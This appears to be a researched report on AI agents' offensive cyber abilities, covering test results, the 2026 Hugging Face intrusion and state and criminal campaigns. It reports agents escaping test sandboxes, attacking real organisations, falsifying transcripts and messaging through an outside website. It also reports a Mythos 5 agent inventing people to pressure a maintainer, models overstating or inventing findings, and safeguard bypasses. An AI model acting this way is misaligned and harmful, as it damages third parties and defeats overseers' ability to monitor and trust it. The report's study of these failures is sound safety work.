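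Irregular avoided this problem by testing evasion directly, with tasks in which the goal was to stay undetected. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, hardly better than Sol. Irregular's 22 short challenges cover attacking networks, exploiting flaws and evading detection, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Since it averaged 100% in the first two categories, the two challenges it never solved must both have tested evasion.

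For most skills, an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Evasion often doesn't allow this, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. If an intruder could be detected at three separate points and got past each 52% of the time, it would remain unnoticed in only 14% of attacks. With five such points, the figure would fall to 4%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real detection points are neither independent nor equally difficult to pass, but a score of 52% is much less useful to an attacker for evasion than for finding flaws.

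Models also seem to have improved more slowly at avoiding detection than in other areas. In Google DeepMind's tests in 2025, a Gemini model did far better at avoiding detection than at exploiting flaws. On Irregular's tasks, Astra did better at exploiting flaws, although the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable.

One possible reason agents struggle to evade detection is that they get little feedback on it. An agent can see at once whether a password works or an exploit runs, and adjust its next attempt, but it usually can't see whether it has alerted a defender. This makes it harder for the agent to correct mistakes during an attack. It probably also makes evasion harder to train, since developers would need a realistic simulation of the defenders. If this is right, evasion could improve quickly once developers or attackers build such simulations.

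Few published tests include defenders who respond. The Fudan University benchmark had a simulated defender in only a few of its networks, and its researchers tested older models, so the results don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform.

A noisy attack can still succeed if nobody reacts in time. If an agent with a foothold in Marlow's network started work at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it would finish before 9:30 on Saturday morning at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra would finish by early Sunday afternoon. Marlow's two IT employees would find the warnings on Monday. AISI's test had no security team, but that hardly limits how well its results apply to a company like Marlow. The results so far don't show whether the Astra models could get past a bank's overnight security analysts.

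The most informative experiment would be to run the same range with and without defenders, because any difference in the results would come from the defence. It would be expensive, and the outcome would depend on how good the defenders were, as Sperisen and colleagues warned. AISI could partly solve the second problem by using several teams of different strength, including an automated one that responds the same way every time. It should also record when each team first noticed the intruder. A model caught after ten minutes and one caught just before the final step have both failed, but the second would probably have succeeded against a slower team.

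## What did models do to real organisations during testing?

Zero Energy had no defenders, and the models started inside the network. Four months earlier, OpenAI's models had attacked a real company, Hugging Face, from outside over the internet, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a specified flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

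Some of the agents left their test environment. On 11 July they entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, using exposed login details and previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI, by the time the attack ended on 13 July, they had run commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

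Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an AI agent system had carried out from start to finish, and left open whether the system used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a model that anyone can download. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

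To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines.

OpenAI didn't yet know that its own models were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. It was asking, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later a security alert pointed to agents inside OpenAI's research network. On 20 July its investigators connected the two cases when they found stolen login details that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI told the public the next day.

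OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to ExploitGym, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. The system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

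OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all work with the model mainly responsible. Forlini (2026) reported a wider pause in some of the company's training in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

### Which model was responsible, and what did it want?

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" were responsible. A week later it corrected this to say that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The original wording could easily have led readers to think that OpenAI was about to sell a model that could do this. According to the August review, the prototype was mainly responsible and was comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work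 with other agents.

Sol's part was much smaller. One of its agents repeated a break-in technique on another server, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get much further. This fits Sol's later failure on Zero Energy. It is less clear why the prototype was so much more dangerous than a model of similar size. It may have been better at hacking, or mainly more likely to keep going and to work with other agents.

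The account of the motive also changed. OpenAI first said that the models attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks and had worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not help them.

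OpenAI's August review also describes this mistake, although it still gives the search for solutions as a main cause. Its figures support the link with impossible tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

Wijk and colleagues, a team of two investigators from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part. The counts are approximate because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, received incomplete records and had to rely on AI to read most of them. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators said they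 had disclosed any other removals that were important to their conclusions.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. The investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use, so the two reports may describe different records. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reported in September that agents had also used an outside website to exchange messages, and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks.

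### Incidents at AISI, Anthropic and Meta

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. They traced it to a cyber range where agents had been allowed to use the internet, so in this case no model had escaped. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

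In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, included such actions. That rate may not hold elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used what an earlier one had left online, and errors in the instructions had made some agents believe that the task had no legitimate solution.

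After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected to the internet.

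In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used what the software collected to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's web application. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three victims by the time it published its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

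When there were signs that the targets were real, Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the research model stopped. Anthropic took this as tentative evidence that newer models behave better, but three different incidents are too few to show a trend.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and later paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It has revised its account of the incidents twice. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models for explaining away evidence and being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes Anthropic's later admission that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

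SecurityWeek reported that the first review had missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then had Claude examine 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had also exploited a flaw in another organisation's service. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the cause was the same mistake as in Anthropic's tests. Irregular, which had supplied the test environment in both cases, said that Meta's model had neither escaped nor done anything sophisticated. In a letter to Meta,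 the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether the company could detect such behaviour as it happened.

Willison (2026) noted that Google knew in July of three similar cases but did not disclose them until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google said its model had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

### What real targets add to the range results

The Hugging Face attack fills a gap in AISI's results because the models started outside the network, chose the target themselves, got in without a prepared route and copied private data. OpenAI said in July that the incident showed that the abilities measured on cyber ranges carry over to real settings. That is clearly right for Hugging Face, but one incident doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed. Some of the agents' attempts failed, and nobody has published a success rate.

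Hugging Face also had people and software watching for intruders, but they seem to have detected the attack late. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, says the company responded "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, two days after the agents got in. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The agents may therefore have benefited from a quiet weekend, like the intruder in Marlow's network.

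OpenAI says that Hugging Face stopped the activity on its systems, but many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The defenders' response therefore does not fully explain why the attack ended. The incident shows that models can do a lot before a real security team shuts them out. It is weaker evidence that they could keep an attack going against a team that responds at once.

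OpenAI describes the systems its agents attacked as "hardened production environments", but no independent assessment of Hugging Face's defences supports that description. Hugging Face is unusually exposed because its business requires it to process files from strangers, so a bank's internal network could be much harder to enter.

The other incidents reveal less about the limits of the models' skill, because Claude used basic techniques and Irregular said much the same of Meta's model. They do show that some real organisations are as poorly defended as The Last Ones. *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar, 2026) argues that the incidents are mostly about AI companies failing to contain their models, and that familiar security basics still determine the outcome. That fits Anthropic's cases well but Hugging Face less well, because the agents there used zero-days. Even then, good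 basic security can limit how far an intruder gets.

The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence of autonomy than JADEPUFFER, because a person chose JADEPUFFER's victim, while OpenAI's staff had only set the goal of solving a test. However, the test was a hacking task, many of its problems were impossible, and the usual safeguards were missing. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and scaffold that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell, with the largest drop being more than 100-fold. An ordinary user is therefore much less likely to set off such an attack by accident.

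This is little comfort if a person orders the attack, because they would try to remove the safeguards. The agents would also have a more useful aim than finding out about a scoring program, and might waste less effort than they did at Hugging Face, where they sometimes got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause.

But an attacker would have needed comparable resources. The prototype was available only to a small number of OpenAI's staff, and some agents could use far more reasoning than OpenAI's products allow. OpenAI has not published how much computation the attack used. It may have used far more than a run on Zero Energy, since hundreds of agents took part for days.

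## Have criminals and states used AI that attacks on its own?

Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but ten months earlier Anthropic had caught people deliberately using its models to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic named GTG-1002.

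### The GTG-1002 campaign

The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It banned the accounts and informed the authorities and the affected organisations.

People chose the targets. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen login details, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People decided when to go from surveying a target to attacking it, whether to use the stolen login details, and what data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At that ratio, one person could supervise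 about 25 such operations at once.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. The company inferred this mainly from the pace of the requests to Claude, which numbered in the thousands and at times came several per second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

This is good evidence that nobody typed each command, but it can't support a precise percentage, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted commands, hours or decisions. A few human approvals are a tiny share of thousands of requests, yet the attack couldn't continue without them. Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude. Its records would not include any days the operators spent studying targets or checking results on their own machines, so the AI's true share of the work may be lower.

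The operators still had to check results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If an agent in Marlow's network wrongly reports that it has the administrator's password, an attacker who believes it will waste time and may set off an alarm. A scoring program catches the false claim on a cyber range, but a real attacker has to check it some other way.

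GTG-1002 was therefore not an autonomous attack as defined at the outset, since people did much more than set the goal. Irregular came to the same view in late 2025, concluding that the model had given a skilled team useful help but still lacked the reliability and strategic coherence to run a campaign on its own.

### What outsiders could check

Critics objected that Anthropic had released almost nothing that anyone could verify. When a security company describes an attack, it usually publishes technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used and the fingerprints of their files, so that other organisations can search their own networks for them. Anthropic's 13-page report contains none. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic linked the campaign to the Chinese state. MITRE's catalogue entry for the campaign more cautiously describes an actor with a "likely China nexus".

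The report partly explains these omissions. Anthropic wrote that it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, who had the most use for it. It also found that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, so there may have been few distinctive files to list. This doesn't explain why Anthropic left out the internet addresses, or why it couldn't publish even a censored extract from its logs.

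Anthropic had something to gain from the story, because it argues in the same report that companies need models like Claude to defend themselves. But it also admits that the attackers got past Claude's safeguards, that only a few of the intrusions succeeded and that the model invented results, which a company would be unlikely to include in an advertisement. Other investigators have since found attacks with a similar division of labour. This makes Anthropic's general account more credible, but the percentage and the attribution still depend on the company's word.

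### Google's "fully automated" attack

In September 2026 Google's threat analysts said they had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Two months later they said this had changed, according to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026). Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, presented the new case.

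The analysts had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. It used several language models to study security fixes for popular web software, work out what flaw each one repaired, and write an exploit. It then ran the exploit without human approval. Carlini and colleagues had warned of this risk in April. Marlow may now have very little time to install a fix before an attack.

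The same server held data taken from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attribution to Russian speakers is based on Russian comments in the software. Google did not name a group or government.

Otto also reports that Google's analysts believed this was the first attack AI had run from start to finish without human involvement, but the passage he quotes from Google covers only "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Google's Kelli Vanderlee also described it more narrowly in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), as the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to find a flaw, write the exploit and use it to gain access.

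Those are the early stages of an attack. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network and guessing passwords, but neither Otto nor Riley reports whether the agents or a person ran them. The evidence that the attack was autonomous is that the software needed no approval and was found with stolen data. It is reasonable to infer that the software stole the data, but the operator could have stolen some of it by hand. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more careful, telling Information Age that the system could go from a published fix to "an attempted break-in" without a person directing each step.

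### Unit 42's campaigns

Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 published several cases in the second half of 2026. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) described an attacker whose agents breached a company's network within hours. In late November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) compared several campaigns in which attackers used agents.

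*Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September. The victims included government bodies, manufacturers, schools and hotels. In every campaign, a person first broke in through a vulnerable web application and told the agent what to go after, such as the payment system. The agent then explored the network, collected login details, gained wider privileges and moved to other machines. In Marlow's case, a person would break in and ask for the customers' bank details, and the agent would find its own way to the database.

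Unit 42 could tell the agents from the people partly by their speed. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when the agent was. In one attack, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days.

Speed alone is weak evidence of an agent, because an ordinary script is fast too. The agents also changed their approach when something failed, which is stronger evidence. One tried five ways in turn to get wider privileges. In more than half of the campaigns, the agents left notes in their scripts explaining what they were doing and why. This evidence shows that a model chose many of the steps, but not how often a person reviewed the results between bursts of activity and approved the next plan.

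A third investigation, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), looked at attackers who used an open-source agent framework called Cairn. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that "human operators" ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and got into systems or retrieved data at ten. The terms "autonomous" and "AI-assisted" in the two headlines may both be fair if people started each operation and the agents did the technical work.

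Ten out of 19 may overstate the attackers' success rate, because organisations whose data they kept are probably easier to identify than those they failed to breach. In what appears to be the campaign with the single Telegram instruction, the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets with a mix of autonomous and manual methods. According to IT Brew, Unit 42 could confirm only three successes. That is less than 1% of the targets, though there may have been others. Even three victims may be enough for an attacker if each attempt takes little money or effort.

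### Three operations against Japan

TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, analysed three servers that attackers of Japanese organisations had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the results. TrendAI found no evidence that the three operations had the same operator, and did not know which AI models the attackers used.

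The most automated operation took place in October. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an openly available security testing tool that divided the work among 44 agents and could handle every stage from surveying a target to stealing its data. They probed the systems of at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, and at least 16 of those organisations were in Japan. TrendAI inferred that the tool was running the process because each target had a report in the same format, with an index of evidence, which a person taking notes would be unlikely to produce.

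In the second operation, a person led the attack for 24 days and used a language model to speed up planning and write tools. The attacker stole land and business records, login details and email data from a server that still had its default password. In the third, an experienced operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October.

The only theft The Hacker News describes occurred in the second operation, where a person was in charge. CyberStrikeAI could in principle steal data without help, but the evidence from its 19 targets shows only probing. When the main evidence is the tool itself, it is easy to confuse what the tool was designed to do with what it achieved.

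### Attacks on governments and infrastructure

In August 2026 Dream, an Israeli AI company, reported that AI agents attacked Taiwan's government over four days in July. The agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and stole 2,500 personnel records, according to ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Dream said the attackers built their system from open-source agents, which automated much of the intrusion, including planning where to go next.

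Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attacks but said that hackers had used a "hybrid approach" combining conventional operations with AI agents. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) adds that the ministry said the affected agencies had successfully "handled" the incident. Governments have reason to play down breaches, and companies that discover them have reason to stress how new they are. But the two accounts are compatible if people did some of the work outside the system that Dream studied. Experts suspected Chinese hackers, although neither Dream nor Taiwan would confirm where the attacks came from.

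Another campaign against Taiwan, which also targeted Thailand and Afghanistan, seems to have relied on AI as an assistant. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used two commercial AI tools to think through obstacles, rework exploits and write fraudulent web pages. The security company Hunt.io discovered this from the operators' logs on 13 servers in Hong Kong.

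Switzerland announced its first cases in late November. Florian Schütz, director of its National Cyber Security Centre, said that the agency had confirmed five attacks with AI agents and that four had succeeded. Three were against operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the attackers are unknown and that the agency has not named the victims.

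Two days before Schütz gave these figures, the agency had said that the attackers succeeded in every case known at the time. It hasn't explained the change, but learning of a failed attack in between would account for it. Four out of five can't be treated as a success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily and a company is more likely to notice and report an attack that succeeded. The agency also hasn't said how it knew that agents were responsible or what part people played, so the Swiss cases are evidence that such attacks occur but don't show how autonomous they are.

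The table puts the cases with a known division of labour in rough order, from the least autonomous to the most.

| Case and investigator | What the AI did | What people did | Known result | Evidence on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, third operation (TrendAI) | Wrote tools and scripts | Ran the attacks | At least six campaigns | Files on an exposed server |
| Japan, second operation (TrendAI) | Helped with planning and tools | Led the attack | Theft of records and email data | Files on an exposed server |
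| GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | Most technical work | Chose targets, approved key steps | "A handful" of intrusions among about 30 targets | Claude's usage records |
| July–September campaigns (Unit 42) | Most steps after entry | Broke in, set objectives | Intrusions in more than ten campaigns | Speed, changes of approach, notes in scripts |
| Taiwan (Dream) | Mapped systems, cracked accounts, planned next steps | Conventional hacking, according to the ministry | 85 accounts, 2,500 records | Study of the attackers' agent system |
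| Japan, first operation (TrendAI) | Ran a structured process with 44 agents | Set up the platform | Probing of at least 19 organisations | Uniform reports on an exposed server |
| exploit_agent (Google) | Found flaws, wrote and ran exploits | Built and configured the system | Data from victims, mainly French websites | Software that needed no approval |

The order is debatable in places. Exploit_agent comes first when ranked by independence from people, but Unit 42's agents would place higher if ranked by stages completed. They went deeper into their victims' networks than exploit_agent has been shown to go, though they needed a person to get them in.

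### Why there have been so many "firsts"

Within a year, companies and commentators announced at least five firsts:

- In November 2025, Anthropic described GTG-1002 as the first documented attack that AI had largely carried out at scale without human intervention.
- In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first attacker it had identified with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop.
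- In July, Sysdig presented JADEPUFFER as the first ransomware operation that an agent had run end-to-end.
- In August, a headline in Tom's Hardware called the attack on Taiwan the "first-ever end-to-end autonomous cyberattack" on its government.
- In November, Google reported the first attackers to automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws with nobody in the loop.

Most of these claims can be true together because each has a qualification. One is about ransomware, another about zero-days and another about a government. Headlines tend to drop the qualifications, which makes several different attacks each appear to be the first autonomous one.

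The August and November claims are harder to reconcile. If agents carried out the July attack on Taiwan from start to finish, Google's case wasn't the first. Google said in September that it had seen nothing of the kind, but that doesn't settle the question, because its report covered the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, and the attack on Taiwan came just after it. The ministry's description of a hybrid operation suggests that Google's case was more autonomous, at least in the stages it covered.

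The claims also depend on what each investigator can see. Anthropic sees how people use Claude, and a security company sees its customers' networks and whatever servers it finds. Each can honestly report the first case it has found. But attackers don't publish their work, so the first autonomous attack may have gone unrecognised.

### How far to trust the investigators

Most of the companies that report these attacks sell protection against them. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the November findings and promotes a Google product that uses AI to defend against such attacks. Unit 42's reports list related Palo Alto Networks products above the text. Such a company can mislead readers without inventing anything, by choosing the most alarming cases, putting "autonomous" in the title and mentioning the human contribution only in later paragraphs.

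The reports are still useful despite this, since few others have access to the evidence. Some of their findings also run against the companies' interests. Unit 42 found that people still set the objectives, and it confirmed only three successes among more than 460 targets. TrendAI classed two of the three Japanese operations in its report as mainly human work. These details are more persuasive than the headlines because a company that only wanted to frighten customers would have left them out.

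Government agencies report the same thing. In the week of the Swiss announcement, Italy's national incident response team said it had directly observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours. Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September, according to The Hacker News. The agencies published few details, and the companies, which published more, had a commercial interest. Together, their reports leave little doubt that attackers now use agents to carry out large parts of real intrusions.

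These cases can't show how common such attacks are. Google, TrendAI and Hunt.io all learned about operations from servers that the attackers had failed to secure, so their cases over-represent careless attackers. A careful intelligence service would be less likely to leave its tools exposed. The Swiss agency reported that the number of freely accessible AI attack tools had nearly doubled since October, but, as The Hacker News points out, that figure counts tools, not attacks.

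### Fast, noisy and after old weaknesses

The clearest advantage agents give attackers is speed. In one case from Google's September report, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used agents there. The agents obtained thousands of login details in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems, according to SiliconANGLE.

Attackers are also quicker to use newly published flaws. In August, two flaws in the print-management software PaperCut became public. Within a day, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Within four days, attackers had begun a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, so monthly security updates would have come far too late. The security company GreyNoise believes the attackers also used language models to build their exploits. Riley reports that in one victim's network, they went from a first foothold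 to administrator control of the whole network within minutes.

Exploits written quickly don't always work. After the developers of the programming language PHP repaired two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Claude's false claims in the GTG-1002 campaign were an earlier example of the same problem. An agent that can test its own exploit, as exploit_agent did, may be able to discard the failures without a person's help.

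Agents also leave many traces. Google found that this makes unrestricted agents easier to detect than human intruders, which fits Irregular's finding that models are much better at exploiting flaws than at avoiding detection. But the Italian team notes that each action may look like normal use of the system, so defenders have to notice patterns in where the requests come from, how quickly they arrive, and in what order. Marlow's two IT employees are unlikely to spot these patterns by reading logs, although software could do some of the work for them.

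Some of the signs that expose these agents may disappear. The explanatory notes that gave away Unit 42's agents do nothing on the victim's machine, and attackers who read the report can try to remove them. Attackers could also make an agent less conspicuous by slowing it down, but they would lose some of the speed that made it attractive.

Agents mostly exploit old weaknesses. Britain's NCSC listed login details left in shared code, badly configured systems and missing or default passwords. TrendAI wrote that the attackers' work still consists of "looking for unlocked doors", and that AI lets them try thousands at once. Ordinary precautions therefore still work. There is no clear counterpart in these criminal cases to the novel research that the Astra models carried out on Zero Energy, perhaps because attackers can find enough victims without it.

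However, zero-days may be becoming more common. According to Otto, Google counted 22 that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from a monthly average of 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. August could be an outlier, and the count includes flaws that people found without AI.

A breach of several US government agencies may prove more serious. On 4 December *The New York Times* reported, citing US officials, that hackers linked to China had probably used an AI tool called Artex to get into sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Artex is one of the agent frameworks that Google had warned about five weeks earlier in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), after attackers used such tools in "highly-automated intrusions". These networks should be much better defended than a French entertainment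 website. Whether the case shows that agents can defeat strong defences depends on how the attackers got in and how much of the work people did.

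## How soon do models that anyone can download catch up?

Anthropic could monitor the GTG-1002 attackers and ban their accounts because every request to Claude passed through its servers. A developer can't do this to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Whether "current AI systems" can carry out an attack therefore depends on whether the term means the strongest models overall or the strongest ones that an attacker can run without such oversight.

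Developers and governments can restrict access to the strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

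Nobody can disable a model that people have already downloaded. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once its weights (parameters) were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model for two weeks before Z.ai published the weights.

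Filters, monitoring and bans only work if the developer controls access. Refusal training stays in the model, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Many attackers wouldn't need to, since the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in its test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but SaferAI's result for the previous GLM model also suggests weak safeguards.

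Running a large model privately takes serious hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a desktop computer has. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would need about 160 gigabytes. Attackers can rent machines with that much memory, so the hardware requirement mainly adds to their expenses.

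### From a score to a number of months

To calculate how far open-weight models are behind, testers take the score that an open-weight model reaches now and look for the first closed model (one with private parameters) that reached it:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with that score

AISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, after Z.ai released it in June. On 70 of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so the lag was four months. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

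These two results give AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The new range fits the best open-weight model better than the other one AISI tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks, V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for cyber tasks when it came out. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best closed models on that test.

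V4-Pro is much cheaper than Opus 4.5, though. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although retrying won't help with tasks the model can't solve.

The difference in ability depends on how fast the closed models are improving as well as on the lag in months. If the closed models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag means a bigger difference.

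### Kimi K3 on The Last Ones

AISI and its US counterpart CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July, a week after Moonshot released it and before the weights were public. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. This shows that K3 can finish the range but gives only a rough idea of how often. A model with a true success rate of 30%, the rate Mythos Preview achieved in April, would finish at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. So K3 may have been nearly as reliable as Mythos Preview, the first model to solve the range. It was almost certainly less reliable than the best models of July, since a model with a true rate of 65% would do that badly in fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten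 attempts.

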